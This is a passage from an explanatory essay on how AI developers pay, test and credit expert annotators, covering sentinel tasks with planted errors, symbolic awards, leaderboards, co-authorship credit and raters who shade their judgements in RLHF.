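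There are two ways around these results, and neither is attractive. The first is to fine the expert for mistakes. Yin and colleagues assume that payments can't be negative. Without that assumption, the developer could pay the expert a small fixed fee and charge her $50 for each wrong answer. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she would again choose an effort of 0.5, and her expected fines would be only 25 cents an answer. The threat of being sued for a mistake already keeps doctors careful in a similar way. But few contractors would risk $50 on a task that pays about 40 cents, especially if the developer's own answer key might be wrong.

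The second is a prize for a perfect batch. The proof for complicated rules applies only to a single rule that must keep working as the error rate falls, but a developer can change its rule as that happens. Suppose the developer pays about $82 for a batch of 100 answers if all of them are right, and nothing otherwise. At an error rate of 1%, the expert's best effort is again 0.5, and the expected cost is about 50 cents an answer instead of $50. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batch has to contain 1,000 answers to have the same effect. The developer also needs to know the right answer to every question in the batch, and an expert who works exactly as hard as the developer wants still loses the prize about 39% of the time.

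All this assumes that experts work only as hard as their pay requires, but the best evidence on real experts is less gloomy. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone beat about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists with access to it did no better on average than those without. Instead of approving everything, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

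Overestimating the AI's error rate could explain part of this. In the formula, effort depends on what the expert believes the error rate to be. At $10 per correct answer, she would choose an effort of 0.1 if she knew the true rate was 1%, but 0.5 if she thought it was 5%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such mistaken beliefs affect where workers put their effort. Developers shouldn't count on these beliefs, though. A radiologist who sees thousands of correct readings will eventually adjust her estimate, and one who knows she is in a study may work more carefully than usual.

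Bastani and Cachon's more practical advice is to use an AI that makes its errors in predictable kinds of cases. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time, but all of its errors fall in a tenth of the answers that an expert can recognise, such as those about patients with several diseases. Within that tenth it is wrong 10% of the time, so the developer pays only $5 for each correct answer there, and nothing for checking the rest. This catches as many errors as before for about 48 cents per answer overall, compared with almost $50. Cachon also recommends making inspection faster, for example with a better review screen, which lowers the cost of effort in the model.

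### Planting errors for experts to find

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to add errors on purpose rather than rely on the AI's natural ones. The developer chooses a small share of tasks at random, called sentinel tasks, and makes the assistant's suggestion wrong on each. The expert knows how common sentinel tasks are and what she earns for correcting one, but not which tasks they are. Data companies already use test questions with known answers, but these can't replace sentinel tasks, because an expert who copies the AI's suggestion passes whenever it is right.

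With a share ρ (rho) of sentinel tasks and a bonus b for each one she corrects, her best effort in the simple model is

e = ρ · b

The expert's effort and expected bonus no longer depend on the AI's error rate. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she corrects half the sentinels she sees. Her expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per task, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

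The cost of catching each real error still rises as errors become rarer. Counting only the bonuses, it is about $5 at an error rate of 10%, $53 at 1% and $526 at 0.1%. These costs are far below those in the table, but a developer should still consider how much harm an error would do. Spending $526 is well worth it to stop a dangerous drug dose, but not to correct a mislabelled photograph of a dog.

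In one case of the model that Yin and colleagues solve, a developer that wants the most precise estimate for its money should spend as much on bonuses as on fixed pay. With 25 cents of fixed pay per task and sentinels on 5% of tasks, the best bonus is $10. This calculation ignores the cost of making the sentinels, which could be large if a cardiologist has to write them.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, one of Americans' opinions after the 2020 election and one of protein structures. It reached the same precision as the alternatives with about 80% less money on the first and about 70% less on the second. It also beat them when the annotators put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort. But these annotators were simulated and programmed to respond to bonuses much as the theory assumes. The experiments therefore test the statistical method, and a trial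 with real experts would be needed to test whether bonuses make people check more carefully.

### How planted errors could fail

The most obvious danger is that experts learn to spot the sentinels. An expert's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. If she can partly tell the two apart and puts the chance at 4% instead of 5%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always tell them apart, she has no reason to check the ordinary tasks.

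Sentinels are hardest to recognise when they are real past mistakes that someone has already caught and corrected. Yin and colleagues recommend mixing these with invented mistakes, because a developer may not have enough real ones. Real ones will become scarcer as the AI improves, and a mistake from last year's model may look out of date beside this year's answers. Experts who share notes online could also recognise a sentinel that the developer has used before.

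Invented errors are easy to produce but can teach the wrong habit. If a developer plants wrong drug doses by multiplying them by ten, the cardiologist will learn to glance at the numbers, and may miss an answer that recommends a sensible dose of a drug the patient shouldn't take. Yin and colleagues point out that an invented error doesn't have to look natural if finding it takes the same careful reading as finding a real one. A single wrong word deep in a long report would work. A wrong number also has to be far enough off that a careful expert would reject the answer, but not so far off that a careless one would notice.

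The model assumes that an expert never changes a right answer to a wrong one. But a real expert who earns $10 for each error she finds might start "correcting" answers that were fine. A developer can guard against this by including some answers it knows are right and deducting part of her bonus if she changes them.

Some work has no agreed right answer. The safety researchers who rated research proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed at first, so a developer could hardly plant a "wrong" rating and punish experts for accepting it. The developer could instead plant a smaller flaw in a proposal, such as a sample size that contradicts the proposal's own calculation. This would test whether an expert read the proposal, but not whether she judged it well.

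Hidden tests can also reduce experts' trust. Yin and colleagues mention this only briefly, asking for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. Experts in the model know the rate and the bonus from the start, so the method does not depend on keeping the testing secret. A developer can put both in the contract, show experts afterwards which tasks were sentinels, and let them dispute the answers. It should keep the fixed pay high enough that an expert who misses a sentinel loses only a bonus and can still pay the rent. It must also remove every planted error that an expert misses before the error gets into the training data or, worse, a patient's notes.

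### When experts let another AI do the work

Besides accepting the developer's own AI suggestion, an expert can take a shortcut by pasting the task into a different chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. In a second experiment, asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut use by about half. These were ordinary crowd workers using much weaker models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a cardiologist does today. The temptation has surely grown, because a chatbot's answer is now much more likely to be accepted.

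Sentinel tasks are less useful against this shortcut. The developer can make its own assistant give a wrong dose, but it can't control a competitor's chatbot, which may spot the error in seconds. The expert then collects the bonus for work that the developer could have bought from the competitor for a few cents. For cases where the developer can't control the assistant, Yin and colleagues suggest using tasks that AI actually gets wrong. They admit that these tasks are not typical of the rest, and such tasks will be harder to find as models improve.

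Paying people extra to think for themselves sounds like a simpler answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a formula for when someone should accept an AI's answer. If a correct answer earns γ (gamma), a wrong one costs β (beta), and working it out costs λ (lambda) in effort, she does best to accept when

AI's accuracy ≥ her own accuracy − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose an expert gains $1 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and dislikes the effort of thinking as much as losing 20 cents. If she would be right 90% of the time on her own, she does best to accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. A bonus of about 22 cents for each correct answer she works out herself would remove this bias toward accepting a less accurate AI's answer.

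Holstein and colleagues then tested such bonuses on 180 people from Prolific, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's suggestion or choose from a list themselves. One group got 6 pence for every right answer. A second got 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved that photograph themselves. The third got 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the photograph themselves and the AI was unsure about it.

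| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every photograph mostly paid people to say they had done the thinking. One participant admitted that even when the AI was right, they would "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus". Not all of the 45% were cheating, however. That figure would also include anyone who looked hard at a photograph and agreed with the AI, since the bonus left them no reason to use the button for accepting its answer.

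The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the effect on behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report the changes in accuracy as highly significant, but the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary calculation shows that chance could easily produce differences that small, and could even explain the gain from 49.9% to 57.3%. The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally tiring, and people got through fewer photographs.

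The participants were not experts, and working with photographs is very different from medical work. But the experiment shows that people can easily claim a bonus for independent work without doing the work. A sentinel bonus is harder to cheat because copying the AI's suggestion never earns it.

Santy and colleagues would rather make shortcuts unappealing than try to detect them. They object to people handing a whole task to AI without thought, but not to every use of AI. This distinction seems right for experts too. A cardiologist who has a chatbot check her arithmetic may write a better rubric. The developer should say which uses it allows and ask her to disclose what she used. If it wants an opinion formed without AI, it may have to pay her for an hour on a video call.

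### Paying for three different jobs

None of these experiments compared hourly pay, pay per task and bonuses for the same expert work on AI. The right choice depends on how easily the developer can tell good work from bad, which varies between routine checking, writing rubrics and open-ended judgement.

Suppose a cardiologist checks a chatbot's drafts, and one draft in 20 has a planted error. A careful check takes three minutes, so she can do 20 an hour. If she skims, she can do 60 an hour but catches only one in ten of the planted errors. If she dawdles, she does five an hour and catches all of them. The table shows what she would earn per hour under four contracts, each of which pays $100 for careful work.

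| Contract | Careful | Skimming | Dawdling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 a draft | $100 | $300 | $25 |
| $3 a draft, plus $40 per planted error caught | $100 | $192 | $25 |
| $60 an hour, plus $40 per planted error caught | $100 | $72 | $70 |

Pay per draft rewards skimming so strongly that even a $40 bonus doesn't make up for it. Yin and colleagues' model doesn't show this problem because its experts can't choose how many tasks to do. Of the four contracts, only hourly pay with a bonus makes careful work pay best. This contract would stop working if skimming caught a third of the planted errors, since an expert who skims would then find as many per hour as one who checks carefully. The developer would then have to plant errors that are harder to see or limit the number of drafts per hour.

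A fixed price works better for rubrics, because a rubric is easier to inspect than a check that found nothing. The developer could offer $200 for a rubric that should take two hours, and pay after a second cardiologist accepts it. *Biology Open* used similar terms. The price should cover the whole rubric, because paying per criterion would encourage long lists of trivial criteria. Hourly pay is safer for the first few rubrics in a new field, when neither side knows how long a rubric takes and the expert might rush if the price were fixed.

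The developer could also pay the cardiologist a bonus if her rubric works. It could set aside ten good answers and ten with serious faults, and pay the bonus if the rubric gives the faulty ones clearly lower scores. She must not see these answers before she writes the rubric, or she could write criteria to fit them. This test would catch carelessness, but it would not catch her withholding something that only she knows.

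Hourly pay suits open-ended judgement, such as choosing the better of two research proposals. A fixed price per proposal rewards quick first opinions, which *TASTE* found to be very unreliable. A bonus for agreeing with other experts is worse, because it pays each expert to guess what the others will say, and two experts could earn it by pasting the proposals into the same chatbot. A bonus for being proved right could take years to pay out, and most of the proposals will never be carried out.

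More money may not help much with this kind of work. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which pay for performance improved quality only on tasks where extra effort made a difference. Paying a researcher with poor taste another $50 an hour won't improve their taste. The developer would do better to try out several experts on past proposals whose results it already knows, keep the best ones, and pay two of them to argue about each new proposal for an hour. At $100 an hour each, that costs $200 per decision, which is worth paying to decide how a team spends the next three months, but not to decide which of two chatbot answers sounds friendlier.

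## Rewarding experts with credit, awards and rankings

Experts also work for recognition, which can cost a developer far less than an hourly fee. A cardiologist may value an award from other cardiologists, her name on a published benchmark or a high place in a ranking, even if no money comes with it. Recognition can keep experts contributing, but it can also shift their contributions toward whatever earns it.

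### An award with no prize money

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested whether an award with no material value could keep new editors on German-language Wikipedia. Newcomers had good reason to leave, since an established editor had to approve their changes before the public could see them, and other editors often deleted their work.

The experiment ran for eleven monthly rounds, from September 2012 to July 2013. Each month a program found about 3,000 people who had just made their first edit to an article. Gallus kept those who had contributed at least twice over five or more days, then removed vandals, advertisers and second accounts. That left about 370 people, and Gallus picked 150 at random to receive an award called the "Edelweiss with Star". Winners got a picture and a message on their discussion page, and their usernames appeared on an official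 page at Wikipedia's Swiss portal, backed by respected editors.

The table compares the 1,617 winners with the 2,390 newcomers who met the same conditions but did not win, 4,007 people in all.

| Still active | Winners | Others |
|---|---|---|
| In the next month | 42% | 35% |
| In the next month, editing articles | 36% | 32% |
| In the first quarter after the award | 52% | 47% |
| In the second quarter | 34% | 31% |
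| In the third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| In the fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| In the fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The award raised the share of newcomers who stayed active in the next month by 20%, and the share who still edited articles by 13%. It took about 14 awards to keep one more newcomer active for that month. A gap of five percentage points remained when Gallus ignored edits to the award page and to winners' own pages, so winners weren't just coming back to say thank you.

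The gap lasted four quarters, and by the fifth it was small enough to be chance. Some of the later effect may come from second and third awards, which a committee gave to selected winners during the first two quarters. Gallus also warns against relying on a single surprising result, and calculates that someone who gave the idea a 10% chance of being true beforehand should now give it 69%. That figure is probably too low for the result in the first row of the table, because the calculation uses only the fact that a result passed the usual 5% significance test, and this one passed easily.

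Career prospects can't explain the effect. Most editors use pseudonyms, so an employer looking up a winner's real name would find nothing, and a newcomer award for a month-old account would add little to a CV. Gallus suggests that winners felt noticed, or began to think of themselves as part of the community. Showing off to other editors probably mattered less, since only 94 winners, about 6%, copied the award onto their profile, though others may have held back out of modesty.

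A newcomer with two dozen edits doesn't know whether anyone wants them, and an award removes that doubt. A cardiologist who has reviewed answers for the same developer for two years has little such doubt, and she may find a digital flower a little silly. The result should therefore apply best to a specialist's first month on a platform, when the first rubrics come back with many corrections.

### Awards for people who already contribute a lot

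In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) tested awards on much more experienced editors. Any Wikipedia editor can thank another by posting a "barnstar" on their page. Restivo and van de Rijt selected 200 editors who were among the most active 1% and had never received a barnstar, gave one to each of 100 chosen at random, and counted all 200 editors' edits for 90 days.

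They report that the award raised median output by 60%. By the end of the 90 days, the median winner's total was 2.94 times the number of edits made in the 30 days before the award, compared with 2.21 times for the other group, a difference of only 33%. The difference becomes 60% if both totals include those first 30 days, because subtracting them leaves 1.94 and 1.21. On either reading, both groups slowed down, and the award made the slowdown smaller. An editor who kept the same pace for 90 days would have made three times as many edits as in the previous 30. Five winners stopped editing altogether, compared with 14 of the others.

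Awards also led to more awards. Editors who had no part in the experiment gave further barnstars to 12 of the winners but to only two people in the other group. Those 12 had done no more work than the other winners. A developer that picks its "top reviewers" partly on past awards could therefore end up honouring people who happened to get an award early.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, Restivo and van de Rijt included less active editors, who were still in the most active tenth. Barnstars increased work only among the top 1%, and the less active editors who received one were more likely to stop contributing. The result for the top 1% doesn't look like a second confirmation, because the editors are probably the same people as in the first experiment. In both papers, 19 of the 200 editors in that group made no edits afterwards.

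This is hard to reconcile with Gallus's experiment, in which newcomers responded well despite having done far less than any of these editors. The newcomers' award came from a committee with some standing, while a barnstar comes from one other user. Gallus also mentions earlier evidence that people who learn they do more than average may decide they have done enough, which could apply to a regular editor in the top tenth but hardly to someone who started last month. Neither experiment can show whether these differences explain the results. A developer could start by giving awards to its newest and its most productive experts, and test awards on everyone else before adopting them for that group.

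### When people work for the score

Until May 2016, each GitHub profile displayed how many days in a row the programmer had contributed and their longest streak. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) compared the behaviour of 433,138 programmers before and after the removal.

| | With counters | Without counters |
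|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with a single contribution, within streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all programmers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Weekend share, programmers with streaks of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

Very long streaks became less than half as common. The second row suggests that some programmers had been making one token contribution a day to keep their streak count rising, and such days were most common towards the end of long streaks. The weekend effect is real but tiny. Moldon and colleagues also studied about 1,600 programmers who had joined public challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Some gave up as soon as the counter disappeared, and many who reached day 100 stopped before day 105.

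Every programmer lost the counters on the same day, so the study has no comparison group that kept them, and some differences between one year and the next may have other causes. Other causes are less likely to explain the sharp drop in streaks right after the change. It is reasonable to guess that the single contributions were of little use, but Moldon and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. They also argue that programmers had been keeping up with their friends, since people with streaks were less likely to be connected to each other a year later. But the first measurement counted streaks from any time and the second only those from the past year, so the two are difficult to compare.

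Leaderboards for labelling and red-teaming carry the same risk. Ranking labellers by answers per day rewards skimming, just as pay per draft does. One red-teamer might spend a week finding a single way to get a chatbot to help with a dangerous pathogen, while another finds a trick that makes it swear and reports the trick in 20 wordings. If the ranking counts reports, the second tester leads by 20 to one. The developer should count each trick once and give points for how much harm it could do. Someone qualified then has to set the points and hear complaints about them.

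Ranking testers gives them a reason to hide their methods from each other. If one tester explains how she got past a model's pathogen safeguards, a colleague may use her method to find three more faults and overtake her. A share of the points for those faults would give her a reason to explain it. A developer that mainly wants to encourage regular work could instead show each tester only her own record, so that she loses nothing by helping a colleague.

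### Credit that counts in a career

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI invited experts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be too hard for the models of the time. Anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author of the paper about the exam. The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, and the final version has 2,500 questions.

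The prizes averaged about $38 for each question that reached human reviewers. About 13,000 questions got that far, after several leading AI models failed to answer them, and there was one prize for roughly every 24. For a physicist who could earn $170 an hour, this is poor pay for an evening's work, unless she was confident of writing one of the best 50 questions. Co-authorship was much easier to get, so it probably attracted more people than the money did. But the organisers did not test this by offering credit to some experts and money to others, and many people may simply have enjoyed beating a chatbot.

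Being one of about 1,000 authors is also a fairly weak credential. A hiring committee can't easily tell from the author list whether a candidate wrote one question or 20, so an expert's first accepted question earns much more credit than the tenth. Publishing a list of who wrote each question would fix this with little effort.

The entry rule caused a more serious problem, because the easiest way to write a question that every model gets wrong is to give it a wrong answer key, whether by mistake or not. Reviewers did not have to check a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, an AI-for-biology research laboratory, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers put the figure for such questions at around 18%. Any programme that gives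 credit for stumping a model needs a second expert to solve the problem independently before the question writer is credited on the paper.

Paid trainers often get no credit because of confidentiality agreements like the one Mercor's contractors sign. A lawyer who signs one gives up credit that would have been worth money to her, so the developer has to pay more to attract her. The agreement also makes it harder for her to switch platforms. If she can't prove her record to a competing platform, she has to start there as an unknown, so the first platform can offer her less than her experience is worth.

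Developers have good reasons to keep experts' work secret, since a test question loses its value once it is public, but they rarely need to hide who did the work. Humanity's Last Exam named its contributors and still held back a private set of questions. A platform could give Dr Osei a signed statement that she reviewed cardiology answers for 300 hours in 2026 and that a second physician accepted 94% of her reviews, without revealing any of the answers. The main drawback for the platform is that competitors would find it easier to hire her away.

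A promise of credit may do more to reward people than to recruit them, since public thanks did not make economists more likely to agree to comment on Wikipedia. A statement of credit would be most useful to someone early in their career, or to a contractor who needs to explain a two-year gap in a CV.

### Why respected programmers left Stack Overflow

Credit is worth something only if other people believe the person earned it. On Stack Overflow, experts earn reputation points when other users vote for their answers. In his working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling*, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland's business school argues that AI has made those points less rewarding. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching analysed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputations left at an increasing rate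 as generative AI spread from 2022. Less established users had tended to leave sooner, but their departures didn't speed up in the same way, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

Ching attributes experts' departure to "signal compression". A beginner with a chatbot can now post an answer that looks like an expert's, and readers have trouble telling the two apart. On this account, experts see less point in making the effort once their skill no longer shows, and they leave even though they could still outperform the AI.

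The comparison can't establish this by itself. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, so Ching has to compare users with high and low reputations, who differ in many other ways. The gap could also have narrowed partly because of which users were left. If the least committed newer users leave first, those who remain are more loyal, and their departure rate levels off. The rate among long-standing users may then catch up simply because they started leaving later.

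Experts also had fewer questions to answer. Monthly questions have fallen by nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch, according to TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival*. Someone who used to find ten interesting questions a week and now finds two may stop visiting, even if the site still shows their skill clearly. The site already had difficulty keeping users before ChatGPT, according to Helic and Santos (2025) in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*. Huxiu reports that strict moderation from 2014 onwards closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. Others may have left in anger at the company, whose AI plans led to a moderators' strike (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*).

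Two results fit Ching's explanation poorly. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions fell mainly in familiar topics, and that novel questions made up 40.9% of posts seven months after ChatGPT's launch, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Experts should stand out more on novel questions. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* describes research that found that posting declined similarly among novices and experts, and that users' ratings of posts did not drop significantly. Those ratings should have fallen if many of the best contributors had been leaving.

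Ching's premise that AI answers mixed with human ones is sound, though. Stack Overflow banned AI-written content soon after ChatGPT appeared, as *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) notes, but some users may have ignored the ban. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found that such bans across Stack Exchange made answering less efficient only in communities where AI gave reliable answers, which suggests that contributors there had relied on it.

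*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found a similar pattern in hiring. Before language models, job applicants on an online platform who put in more effort sent employers a stronger signal. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, however, more effort went with a weaker signal.

The shortage of questions probably explains more of the departures, because it affects experts whether or not they care about status. A site could test this by sending one random group of experts a steady supply of good questions and giving another group a badge for answers they wrote without AI. If Ching is right, the badge should keep more experts on the site than the questions do.

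AI developers need to give credit for something a chatbot can't easily fake. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code that others submit, suggests what that could be. In the survey, 82.4% of reviewers said that professional responses to their first comments influenced them strongly, and 81.2% said the same of evidence that the contributor had tested the code, but only 23.4% said so of an active GitHub profile. A lawyer can get a polished rubric from a chatbot in a minute, but she would struggle to defend each criterion to another lawyer if she hadn't thought about it. A record of rubrics that experts had successfully defended in this way would be worth more than a count of rubrics they had submitted.

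### Choosing the kind of award

A surprise award is safer than a promised one for people who already like the work, as it was for the preschool children who drew for fun. Gallus's newcomers had never heard of the award, so they could not shape their edits to win it, and those who missed out didn't know it. With a promised award, the losers know they have lost. For this reason, Gallus did not give the second and third awards at random, since earlier winners might have worked hard for another one and lost heart when they didn't get it. Promising an award makes sense when a developer needs a specific job done that people wouldn't otherwise do, as with exam questions or a prize contest for finding faults. Experts will also come to expect a surprise award if it is repeated on a regular schedule, such as at the end of every quarter.

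Gallus argues that awards have to stay rare to keep their value, but the edelweiss was less rare than it seemed. It went to about 41% of eligible newcomers each month, while the message to winners mentioned more than 4,000 candidates, which made it sound as if only one candidate in 27 had won. The award page also didn't mention that winners were picked at random from the eligible newcomers. A developer shouldn't copy this, because specialists in a small field talk to each other and would soon find out. The developer could instead thank every expert personally for a good first month, and have a committee of their peers choose perhaps five people in 200 each quarter, with a sentence on what each did well.

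Public credit is more useful to most experts than credit under a pseudonym. Gallus cites an experiment in which promising medals to blood donors worked only when the donors received them in public. But a radiologist may not want her hospital to know that she trains software it might buy to replace her colleagues. The developer could list her under a pseudonym at first and give her a signed record that she can show to anyone she chooses. She can add her name later, for example after changing jobs, but she can't take it back once it is public.

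## Using feedback from experts who have a stake in the answer

A radiologist who rates software that her hospital might buy to replace her colleagues has something to gain from a low score. So does a cardiologist whose employer sells a competing product, or a researcher who has defended one treatment for twenty years and now has to rate answers that recommend another. Any of them could shade a judgement, which means giving a verdict that differs from their real opinion because of how the result could affect them. This puts errors into the data, in contrast to the gaps left by experts who hold back knowledge.

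### Telling shading from honest disagreement

Suppose the cardiologist gives an answer 4 out of 10 when her colleagues give it 8. She may be protecting her employer, she may think the answer is poor, or she may have skimmed it. A developer can test for carelessness by showing her the same answer a month later. If she gives it 4 again, she probably chose the score deliberately, but it still may not be her honest opinion.

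This check should come first, because careless ratings are common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings reflect no real preference, since people will answer even when they have no opinion. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's rankings.) When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in a particular direction, so a lean in someone's ratings doesn't prove that she had a motive.

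The developer can then compare the cardiologist's ratings of different products. If she is harsher than her colleagues on all of them, she is strict. If she is harsher only on products from her employer's competitors, her stake may be the reason. But people often join a company because they believe in its method, so she could show this pattern even if her scores are sincere. The developer can stop using her ratings of competitors and keep the rest without settling the question or accusing her of anything.

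### What competition did to reviewers in the laboratory

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) ran an experiment in which reviewers could gain by being unfair. They had 144 people draw pictures on a computer and submit them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, everyone also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their artists money. Artists and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

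In one version of the game, every displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the competitive version, the successful artists shared the reward. If three artists share $12, for example, each gets $4, and a fourth would reduce that to $3. A reviewer who had submitted to the same exhibition could therefore gain by keeping a good picture out.

Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Balietti explains in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation) that some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures that were competing with their own. To check the reviews, the team collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people outside the game. By those ratings, competition did not significantly increase creativity. Competing reviewers rejected more pictures, but the accepted ones were no better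 on average because more of the good ones were rejected too.

The participants were not specialists, and there is no agreed standard for a good drawing. A reviewer can mark down a picture with little risk of being proved wrong, whereas the guidelines can prove a cardiologist wrong for rejecting a correct dose. The result should therefore apply best to open-ended judgements. It also shows a limit of anonymous review, since reviewers could mark down a competing picture without knowing who drew it. A developer whose experts review each other's rubrics should pay a fixed price for each accepted rubric instead of dividing a pool of money among the experts, though the rubrics may be less varied.

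Asking for rankings instead of scores also makes shading harder. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that when scores are averaged, a selfish reviewer does best by giving everyone the lowest score, however good her own work is. She can't do this with a ranking, because someone has to come first. In their example with five reviewers, no fixed strategy beat honest ranking in every case, so a reviewer who wanted to cheat had to know how her own work compared with the rest.

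Some rules go further and prevent a reviewer's ranking from affecting her own position at all. Stelmakh and colleagues say these rules use the data less efficiently and may lead reviewers to put in less effort. They propose instead a statistical test of whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would. The test assumes that a reviewer's honest preferences are unrelated to the work she produces. This is doubtful for experts, who tend to use the methods they admire, although the test tolerates some exceptions.

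### How one expert can move a model

The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on several experts' preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods meant to find the behaviour that labellers value most on average. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

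Their simplest example has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and the other only about thoroughness. Answer A is moderately good at both, while answer B is brief but not thorough at all.

| | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller who wants brevity, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller who wants thoroughness, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
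| **Total if both are honest** | **1.0** | **0.75** |
| Labeller who wants brevity, pretending to dislike thoroughness | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after she misreports** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

If both labellers are honest, the model learns to give answer A. The first labeller doesn't care about thoroughness, but if she pretends to dislike it, the model learns to give answer B. This raises her own value from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the total real value from 1.0 to 0.75.

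Labellers usually just choose between two answers, but they can still exaggerate a preference by choosing too consistently. The standard formula for estimating preference strength assumes that people with a weak preference sometimes choose the other answer. If a labeller picks the brief answer 60% of the time, her estimated preference strength is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If she picks it 95% of the time, the estimate is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. She can therefore make a mild preference look about seven times as strong by choosing the brief answer almost every time.

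*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supports this explanation. In the limiting case where labellers can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it, this kind of training approaches a voting rule that nobody can gain by manipulating.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which one dishonest labeller makes the model almost worthless to the whole group. She claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, including her, but that comes with the answer she wants. The example depends on her claiming a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A developer can make this harder by limiting the weight of any one person's ratings.

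### What a median prevents

Using the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, also limits each person's influence. If five cardiologists' honest ratings of a chatbot are 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, the median is 7.

| What happens | Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 7 |
| An expert who would give 6 gives 0 | 0, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 5.8 | 7 |
| An expert who would give 8 gives 0 | 0, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 5.4 | 6 |
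| Three experts give 0 together | 0, 0, 0, 8, 8 | 3.2 | 0 |

If the hospital buys only chatbots that score at least 6.5, one expert who changes a 6 to a 0 can block the purchase under the mean but not under the median. The median also gives an expert who thinks the chatbot deserves an 8, and wants the final score to be close to that, no reason to lie, because a lower rating could only move the score away from 8.

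But a competitor's employee may want the score to be as low as possible, whatever she thinks of the chatbot. In the third row, she believes it deserves an 8 but still gains by giving it a 0, because that lowers the median to 6. Using the median limits how far she can lower the score, but she still has a reason to lower it. Most of the theory is about people who want a model to share their preferences, so it offers less protection against people who want the model to fail.

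The second row could also describe an honest expert. Perhaps four cardiologists missed a dangerous drug interaction and the fifth gave the chatbot 0 because she noticed it. Taking the median discards her warning just as it would discard a lie, so the developer should read the reasons for an unusual rating before ignoring it.

### What the median costs in training

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to training. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, such as brevity, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates that fit the data.

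They need a special assumption because no rule works in general. A classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one chosen labeller, consider only two fixed options, or pick between such rules at random. Suppose the rule follows one of five labellers, who slightly prefers answer A to answer B. The other four love B and see no value in A. The rule picks A, which has a total value of 1, while B has a total of almost 5. With k labellers, any strategyproof rule can do k times worse than the best choice.

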